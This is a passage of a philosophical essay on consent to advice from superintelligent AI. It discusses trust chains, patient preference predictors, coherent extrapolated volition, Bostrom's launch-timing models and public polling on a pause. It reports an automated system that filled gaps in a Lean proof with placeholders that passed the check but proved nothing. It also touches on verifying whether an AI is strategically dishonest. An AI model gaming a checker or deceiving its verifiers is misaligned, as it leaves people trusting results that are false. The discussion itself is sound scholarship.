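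Ji wants AI systems to state what they cannot know and which values they assume, and to suit the circumstances of people least able to withstand a mistake. Ji also wants institutions to record the assumptions behind a recommendation and help people return to options it led them away from. The first proposal would have helped the voters, who could have asked what the score left out. People may be unable to return to an abandoned option once a division of resources has taken effect.

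### Chains of trust and guardian AIs

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who cannot assess an AI themselves could rely on chains of human trust. A farmer might trust her union, which trusts an engineer who has verified that an AI is honest and objective. Her neighbour might trust his church, whose specialists have verified a different AI. If the two AIs agree about the facts, both people have a reason to accept the answer, even though neither can check it.

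A chain is only useful if all its links hold. Suppose a chain has four links, each 95% reliable. The whole chain then holds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Separate chains can make up for one another's failures, but not if they all end in AI systems with the same fault.

The engineer's link may be the weakest. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that verifying an AI's honesty would be difficult, especially if it could reason strategically. They also think that building an honest superintelligence may first require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

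An engineer could try to look inside the system. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a small neural network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The researchers found that it added numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle, a method nobody had taught it. They could recognise the method only because they already knew the mathematics. The most advanced models are vastly larger, and Park says that existing tools reveal only fragments of how they work. An engineer with these tools might catch some dishonest advisers, but could not certify that an adviser was honest.

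Bostrom and Shulman also propose guardian AIs, personal assistants that would help people evaluate what other AI systems tell them. A guardian much weaker than the adviser might miss a subtle trick, while one equally capable would be just as hard for its owner to check. A similar problem arises if two rivals jointly build an AI system to enforce a treaty, because the more skilled one might hide a flaw in it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side inspect it. Humans could likewise design their own adviser and let digital minds examine it for unfairness, but this would work only if humans could build a good enough adviser.

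Limits on persuasion require less understanding of the adviser. Bostrom and Shulman would initially restrict the use of extreme persuasive abilities and let people deal with such systems only through protective interfaces. A government could, for example, allow advisers to answer written questions but not to start conversations, and publish every answer. Since much of the measured effect of AI persuasion fades within months, the government could also require a long wait between the last conversation and the vote. However, rules against forceful argument would also prevent an adviser from forcefully warning people about a bad proposal.

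None of this would deal with a bias that every adviser sincerely shared. Suppose all the leading systems had learned to count a digital mind's pleasure as much as a human's. Each would honestly recommend giving most resources to digital minds. The engineers and guardians would find no deception or trickery, and the chains would all lead to the same answer. The recommendation might be right, but the systems' agreement would not be evidence that it was.

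Humans could choose and test their AI advisers before anyone drafts a division of resources, which could help when the advisers themselves stand to gain. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people who disagree can all have reason to support a more accurate source of advice before they know what it will conclude, because each side expects to be proved right. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that some people would reject an AI that contradicted their core beliefs and demand one that shared them, so agreement on an adviser might break down as soon as it gives an unwelcome answer.

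### What a proof can settle

In mathematics, people can safely accept advice they don't understand if it is a proof that a proof assistant, such as the program Lean, has checked. A proof assistant checks every step against fixed rules, and its core is small enough for experts to inspect thoroughly. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, even if no human has followed the argument and even if the AI that wrote it is dishonest.

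Park proposes that AI systems used for consequential reasoning should have to state their most important claims in a form a machine can check, but warns that a valid proof may still rest on false premises, pursue the wrong objective or answer a badly framed question. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When one research team used an automated system to translate the disproof into the proof-checking language Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed the translation, but only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. People can therefore skip a proof that a machine has checked, but someone competent still has to read its assumptions and conclusion.

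In the allocation decision, a proof might show that under a given set of rules no human's income could fall below a stated amount, or that digital minds could not amend a certain clause without human agreement. Lawyers and engineers would have to confirm that the rules in the proof matched the rules in force. That would be hard, but much easier than checking all of a superintelligence's reasoning.

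No proof could show that the stated amount was enough for a good life, or that humans ought to accept it, because a proof has to start from agreed axioms and people do not agree on the axioms of ethics. People can check a predicted eclipse by waiting for it, but waiting would not settle this question, because two people can observe the same outcome and still disagree about whether it was worth what people gave up. An AI could check that a person's values were consistent, or predict which option she would choose, but a consistent and predictable person might still choose badly.

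One response is to let AI systems establish the facts and leave the value judgments to the humans who have to consent. This would work fairly well for income and voting rights, which people already know how to value. But a proposal might also offer pleasures or abilities that no human has ever had. To weigh these against what she would give up, a person would have to ask the AI adviser how much they were worth, and she could not check the answer.

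## Patients who cannot decide: predicting what they would have chosen

A person can accept or refuse an AI adviser's recommendation even without being able to check it. But a patient in a coma cannot answer, and her doctors still have to decide whether to start dialysis or restart her heart. Doctors have ways to act on wishes that a patient cannot express, and one proposal for advanced AI would use a similar method for all of humanity.

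### Directives, surrogates and best interests

Some patients have left an advance directive, a document written while they were competent that states which treatments they would accept. Most people never write one, and directives often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Even when patients had expressed their preferences, the orders in their medical records matched them only 30.2% of the time in a study cited by *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*.

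Without a usable directive, doctors generally ask a surrogate, usually a spouse or close relative, to decide for the patient, though they can treat first in an emergency. Most American states tell the surrogate to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. If nobody can answer the factual question, doctors and relatives usually decide according to the patient's best interests, meaning her overall well-being.

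The two standards can conflict. A man who would have refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds might well be better off with one. Surrogates do not always follow the standard they are supposed to. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

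### How well relatives predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the relatives whom the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy, and in several studies physicians did worse than surrogates. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that in studies that included dementia or similar conditions, surrogates' median accuracy was 71%, but results ranged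 from 33% to 100%.

High accuracy does not necessarily mean that the surrogate knows the patient well. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement in the study's four scenarios ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

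Couples tend to be overconfident about knowing each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek et al., 2025) surveyed 667 people over 50 in Switzerland, more than 80% of whom thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. More of them (81.3%) were right about whether their partner would want life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery. But 94.6% of respondents would have declined such treatment, so a stranger who assumed that everyone would decline it would have been right more often than the partners.

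Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. So a surrogate who remembers a conversation perfectly may still be wrong about what the patient would say now.

### Preference predictors

If a stranger with good statistics can predict a patient's choice as well as a spouse can, a computer might do better. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule that used no information about the individual patient. It assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier than those in the full review.

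Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A large survey would record what people of different ages, religions and backgrounds say they would want, and a statistical model would use the answers to estimate what a similar patient would have chosen.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first version to use machine learning, with three models trained on data from 1,811 Swiss people. One used only demographic facts, one used information that a health record would probably contain, and one added more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's partner did, and the best result was 70.6%. That is only modestly better than always predicting yes, which would have been right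 63.3% of the time in Meier and colleagues' sample from the same long-running survey.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious proposal, which is to train a language model further on material by or about one patient, so that it answers roughly as she would. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they are still working on a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which they compare to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the barrier to using predictors in practice is fundamentally a design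 problem, because they have to suit clinical work such as urgent decisions about patients with severe brain injuries.

It is also hard to know whether a predictor works for patients who cannot decide. Researchers can only compare its predictions with what competent people say about imagined situations. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether that was what she wanted. Earp and colleagues point out that if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer might differ from the one she would have given before.

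People who have been surrogates seem to want a predictor's help while still making the decision themselves. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but they thought surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. Some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not have used a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

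### Why a correct prediction may not be enough

Suppose most women of Maria's age and education would refuse a ventilator, so a predictor concludes that she would too. It is right, but her reason is that she watched her father spend his last months on one. She might still be angry to learn that the prediction was based on her education. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports this objection to predictors that rely on population statistics: medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values.

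A personalised predictor might learn about Maria's father from her letters, but it might also rely on a quirk of her vocabulary that happens to go with refusing ventilators. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped develop the 2025 predictor, argued that respecting Maria's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, and that a language model could not understand them. Earp and colleagues reply that people do not always reach their preferences by reasoning, and that it is unclear what kind of understanding a machine would need.

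I think a better reply is that relatives are often right for the wrong reasons too.

Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. A husband who would hate being on a ventilator may assume that Maria would too, and happen to be right. The objection therefore gives doctors little reason to prefer relatives to predictors, though it shows that accuracy is not the only thing that matters.

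Even an accurate prediction also does not authorise treatment in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because Maria has not taken responsibility for the treatment or given anyone the authority to act. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a predictor could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she is still competent. Her approval would then authorise the treatment. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to help judge a patient's best interests, which does not require anyone to pretend that she has decided.

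### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out humanity's volition and act on it.

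The AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind and estimate how that person's wishes would develop. The extrapolation has five main parts:

1. The AI works out what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, as Fred would want box B.
2. It allows for more and better thinking. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
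3. It moves people closer to who they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred, his volition does not include killing Steve.
4. It estimates how people would influence one another if they continued to grow up together, since nobody forms their values alone.
5. It looks for wishes on which the results agree, and acts on those.

A medical predictor estimates what the patient would have chosen as she was. Yudkowsky's AI would estimate what people would choose after they had improved by their own standards, and that estimate would be much harder to check.

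*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) defends the proposal on the grounds that programmers would not have to choose the right moral theory. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal to many people, and that some of our own practices may look just as bad to our descendants. An AI that permanently followed its programmers' principles would preserve their mistakes.

### Where the choices enter

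The programmers would still have to make many choices, and some could determine the answer, such as the order in which the modelled people learn things. Suppose the AI runs two models of Fred to find out how he would divide resources with digital minds. In one, Fred spends a year among digital minds, becomes fond of them, and then reads about what happened to the people of Bikini. In the other, he reads about Bikini first, becomes suspicious of anyone who asks for a sacrifice for the good of all, and never makes friends with the digital minds. Both Freds end up with the same facts but might want very different divisions.

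Yudkowsky recognises that people's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread, and thinks the AI should then leave the question open. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which orders to try and how much their results must differ before the question is left open.

The order of the improvements matters too. The AI can first predict what Fred would regard as wisdom if he knew more, then let that better-informed Fred choose the next definition. It cannot start by predicting what he would regard as wisdom if he were wiser, because it would already need a definition of wisdom to do so. Yudkowsky would let programmers try a second order if the first produced no agreement. If the second also failed, he would have them conclude that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense.

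Programmers would also have to decide how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky calls a volition short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He would give a long-distance volition more weight when it forbids an action than when it calls for one. For example, if our extrapolated selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

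Disagreement between people is harder to deal with. Yudkowsky does not want a simple majority vote, and suggests that a strong preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak preference of 60%. If the AI gives the weak preference a strength of 1 per person, the minority wins with a strength of 7 per person (10 × 7 = 70, against 60 × 1 = 60) but loses with a strength of 5. These numbers are invented, but the AI would need some such scale, and there is no obvious way to compare how strongly different people want things. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky doubts whether the initial design should include this kind of weighing.

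He also accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because that would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone. Instead he considers a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or switch the AI off. The judge might find this hard, because even a good future could be shocking. Yudkowsky compares the judge's task to showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, many of whom would have been horrified by interracial marriage.

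The most important choice in the allocation decision may be whose wishes to count. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let their combined volition decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Digital minds would then have no say in the first round, which might settle much of the allocation before the extrapolation began. Starting with everyone would favour digital minds just as heavily, because someone could copy them by the billion.

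According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky soon regarded the essay as obsolete. The article lists, as one of the proposal's main problems, that human values may not converge.

### Whether hypothetical consent has any force

Substituted judgement and extrapolated volition both appeal to hypothetical consent, which is agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. The political philosopher John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know what position they would have in society. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates this objection by observing that hypothetical water does not quench thirst.

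One could reply to Dworkin that the imagined agreement only shows that there are good reasons for the principles. But then those reasons seem to justify the principles without the agreement. If rational people would consent to a government because the alternative is violent chaos, the danger of chaos justifies the government, and their hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can nevertheless matter. An unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not need to know which. The transfusion is permissible because she would have agreed, whatever her reason, so her hypothetical consent itself helps justify it.

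Enoch then compares patients who would refuse a transfusion. One is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Another is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions and is central to who she is. Enoch argues that these cases involve two concerns about autonomy, which are sovereignty, or having the final say over something that is yours to decide, and non-alienation, or living by your own deep commitments.

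| Patient | Sovereignty at stake | Non-alienation at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, refuses from fear of needles | Yes | No |
| Awake, refuses on religious grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious, would refuse from fear of needles | No | No |
| Unconscious, would refuse on religious grounds | No | Yes |

Hypothetical consent can satisfy a concern for non-alienation, because treating someone as she would have agreed to be treated respects her commitments. But it cannot satisfy a concern for sovereignty, which is about whose decision it is. In Enoch's example, a daughter refuses to pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. Her refusal threatens none of his deep commitments, but whether to have salt is his decision, even though he would have decided against it under better conditions.

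This distinction creates a problem for preference predictors. An accurate predictor would predict that both unconscious patients would have refused, but Enoch thinks doctors may give the transfusion to the man who fears needles. Existing tests measure whether a predictor matches people's choices, not whether it can distinguish a refusal based on fear from one based on commitment. Yudkowsky's third step, which moves people toward who they wish they were, is closer to what Enoch wants, but it would be much harder to test.

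Enoch is also unsure what to do about an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have given in and asked for blood when death was close. A doctor could treat this as a hard case, but the designers of a predictor would have to decide in advance whether it should report what she would have chosen or her commitment to refusing blood.

Enoch thinks sovereignty matters most in politics. A dictator who governed exactly as his subjects' deepest commitments required would still be a dictator. Enoch accepts that governing this way would count in the dictatorship's favour, but he concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. Someone who cares only about results could reject this conclusion, but she would not need to appeal to hypothetical consent.

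### People who can still answer

Doctors use substituted judgement because the patient cannot answer. If she regains competence, they ask her, and her answer replaces the prediction even if the predictor was 99% certain. Most of the humans who would have to live with an allocation decision can be asked directly and can refuse it.

An adult can be competent to decide without having experienced the consequences, as the judge in Ms B's case accepted. A proposal that nobody can fully understand therefore does not put everyone in the position of an unconscious patient. Someone who cannot picture a world shared with digital minds can still say that she does not want to give up her home for it.

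Another of Enoch's examples suggests a more limited use for hypothetical consent. You are about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, and I cannot warn you because we share no language and the interpreter has not arrived. I may be justified in holding you back, since you would agree if you knew the danger. The example would support delaying an irreversible step until people can be told about it, but it gives much less support for taking such a step before they have answered.

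Yudkowsky sets stricter limits on humans overruling each other than on AI overruling them. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", no other human should claim to act on Fred's behalf by overruling him. But Yudkowsky does not think a powerful AI would help Fred by warning him that a wish was fatal and then granting it anyway. That seems right, but refusing Fred's wish is different from taking what belongs to him because a wiser Fred would have given it away. Yudkowsky also says that the extrapolation has no moral authority and that nobody has to change their mind to agree with it, so he does not present it as consent.

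Some people, including infants and people with advanced dementia, cannot be asked for their consent, so a division of resources would need a substitute for it. Extrapolating an infant's wishes may not provide one. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an ordinary adult. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might therefore turn the infant into something its parents would find appalling, so adults would have to supply some of the values.

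For everyone else, predictions would be most useful before the vote, much as a predictor might draft an advance directive for a competent person to correct. An AI could estimate which divisions people would accept after long reflection, and a government could publish those proposals and put them to a vote. Suppose the AI predicted that 90% of people would accept a division after thinking about it for a year, but only 40% voted for it. The government would have a good reason to give people a year to think and then hold another vote. If most people still refused, the government could go ahead only by overriding them.

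## Superintelligence as risky surgery: Bostrom's 2026 comparison

A government could most easily defend overriding people's refusal of something if they would die without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks everyone now alive is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing if it worked as intended, but it might kill everyone if it did not. Bostrom prefers to compare building it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but has only months to live without the operation, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do.

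### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

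(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If medicine improved much less and a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. In the 60-year case, doubling the quality of life raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

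People may not want to maximise their life expectancy. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and that adding $10,000 to the prize might not persuade them.

The paper has two major restrictions. It covers only the interests of people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations does not count against launching superintelligence. It also covers only what Bostrom calls mundane considerations, meaning those that most educated people would not find outlandish. This excludes digital minds with moral status, so the models have no bearing on how humans and digital minds should divide resources after a launch. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

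### How long to wait

A heart patient might postpone surgery until a more skilful surgeon is available, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Developers could likewise delay launching superintelligence while researchers make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates the delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy. The table shows some of the results.

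| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Each further year removes less risk, and after 9.4 years the harm from waiting another year would equal the benefit. Launching then would still carry a 19% risk of killing everyone.

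These results depend heavily on what people want. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of it a year, the best choice under the basic model is to launch now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after a launch to be twice as good, it is to launch now, but if they are mildly averse to risk as well, it is to wait 4.4 years. Engineers might one day measure the initial risk, but only the people concerned can say how much they discount the future and how averse they are to risk.

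Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety work would speed up once researchers had a sufficiently capable system to study. In one scenario, that system is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year until the system exists. The best plan in this scenario is to finish the system and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it fully. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would base the length of the pause on the results of safety tests, and warns that a badly designed pause could push AI development into military programmes or become a permanent ban.

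Even among existing people, the best launch date differs from person to person. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. The comparison with surgery leaves out this conflict, because a surgical patient can weigh her own risks and benefits, while with superintelligence some people would bear extra risk for the sake of others.

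### The patient's own preferences

Critics objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and gives the decision about surgery to a utilitarian planner. His models count the length and quality of lives, but people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, since a cardiologist who tells a patient that surgery would probably lengthen her life has not decided for her. But Bostrom added that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who ought to choose, which is the main question for consent.

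Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand the world they live in by giving them better explanations and perhaps by enhancing their minds. He also observed that most devices are already black boxes to most people. But engineers understand phones and can check one another's work on everyone else's behalf, which might be impossible with a superintelligence. The explanations would also come after the launch, too late to help anyone decide whether to permit it.

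Bostrom accepts that people may care about future generations, and he has said that finding the best date overall would require considering other factors. Even modest concern for future generations can change the answer considerably. One critic adjusted the basic model so that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

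A patient deciding about surgery would also want to know whether failure could be worse than death. In the models, failure means death, but a superintelligence might instead keep people alive in misery, or obey a small group that mistreated everyone else. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good (an invented assumption), the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

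She would want to know about alternatives too, which the *Canterbury* court required doctors to describe. The most obvious one is to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then cost existing people less than waiting ten years would now. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so a reader cannot tell how seriously to take the alternative. (He has said elsewhere that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far.)

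### The objection from footnote 21

In most of the paper, the risk is a probability that everyone dies. In footnote 21, Bostrom writes that one could more generally treat it as the fraction of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A critic used this footnote to compare two deals:

- With a probability of 97%, everyone dies. Otherwise everyone can expect to live 1,400 years.
- A launch certainly kills 97% of people, and the remaining 3% can expect to live 1,400 years.

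The simple model rates a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of benefiting everyone as equal to killing 97% of people to benefit the rest. Most people would find the second deal appalling. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse, because the second deal leaves survivors who could have descendants. If the second deal is plainly wrong, it seems hard to defend a gamble that is worse.

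Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technological progress to continue. Killing people at random would also leave people with radically unequal lives, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

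The first reply is correct, but as the critic pointed out, the objection also applies to the later models. On footnote 21's reading, a 19% risk at launch is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion of the eight billion people now alive. The reply about killing is more interesting, because anyone who gives it concedes that life expectancy leaves out something important about how people come to die. Consent may be part of what is missing. A lottery with these odds would still be terrible if everyone had entered it knowingly and freely, but the losers could not complain that someone had gambled with their lives without asking.

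### Häggström's demand for consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent", an omission he calls shockingly elitist. He thinks most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He considers it an unattractive kind of paternalism to reply that they are confused about their own interests when everyone could die. He asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

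As Häggström notes, the paper does not discuss consent, though Bostrom's later remark about the patient's final decision suggests that he thinks it has some relevance. A surgeon needs a competent patient's permission even when the operation is clearly the better option. The surgeon should disclose calculations like Bostrom's to the patient, but they cannot replace the patient's permission, however high the probability of success.

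Häggström accepts that the medical rule is harder to apply to everyone at once. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks, and any passenger can say no. Giving each of eight billion people the same veto over advanced AI would amount to a ban, and similar vetoes would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything less should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

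A majority vote would make a launch more legitimate, but those who voted against it would still face a risk of death they had refused. Häggström also warns against approving risks one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If developers treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). Voters would need to know whether they were approving one launch or a series.

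### Why the emergency exception does not apply

Doctors may operate without consent in an emergency. In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit limited this exception to cases where the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and where the harm from not treating her is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment might cause. Even then, the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time. The exception exists because doctors cannot usefully discuss anything with such a patient.

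It does not cover someone who is awake, competent and opposed to the treatment. Doctors could treat the burn patient E without consent at first, but not once E was able to refuse.

Most people a launch would affect are in E's later position. They can understand the question at least roughly, and some object. Even if they would agree once they understood the odds, that hypothetical consent cannot replace the answer of a person who is able to give one. The exception might cover infants and people in comas, but nobody could launch a superintelligence for them alone.

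Ageing also doesn't fit the requirement of imminent harm well. It will kill nearly everyone eventually, but most people have decades left, and in many of Bostrom's own calculations the best choice is to wait for months or years, which would leave time to ask for consent. Waiting would also let the disease progress, as it does when a surgical patient wants time to think. At the present rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, and for many of them the harm is imminent.

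The argument from the interests of the dying is stronger than the argument from the emergency exception. A woman of 85 might accept a 20% risk of immediate death for a good chance of another thousand years, and in medicine her neighbour's refusal would not stop her operation. If launching superintelligence required unanimous consent, her neighbours could in effect condemn her to die of old age. But a patient's right to accept a dangerous treatment does not include a right to expose her neighbours to it. She also may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even if she will die without it. Bostrom could answer that launching and waiting both expose people to death, so neither choice deserves special protection. Accepting that answer means giving up the distinction between harming someone and failing to rescue her, which medical consent depends on.

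### What the public has agreed to

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the best-known demand for public agreement, the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement dates from 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The institute says the statement had about 134,000 signatures by 2026.

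The statement therefore treats safety and agreement as separate conditions, much as medicine does. It does not say how much support would count as "strong", or whether "the public" means one country or the whole world. The institute polled only Americans, although Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that it had asked humanity for permission and that nobody developing these systems had.

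In that poll, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but he reached that figure by counting everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that most respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. People who think they cannot stop something may come to tolerate it, as the Bikini islanders may have done, so any later rise in support might reflect resignation.

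Other polls also find that most Americans want AI to slow down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16% opposed it. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause but gave them no argument against one. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a more recent survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

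Americans' support for a ban is less clear. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. The most useful evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters that included counterarguments and made people choose between policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% no rules.

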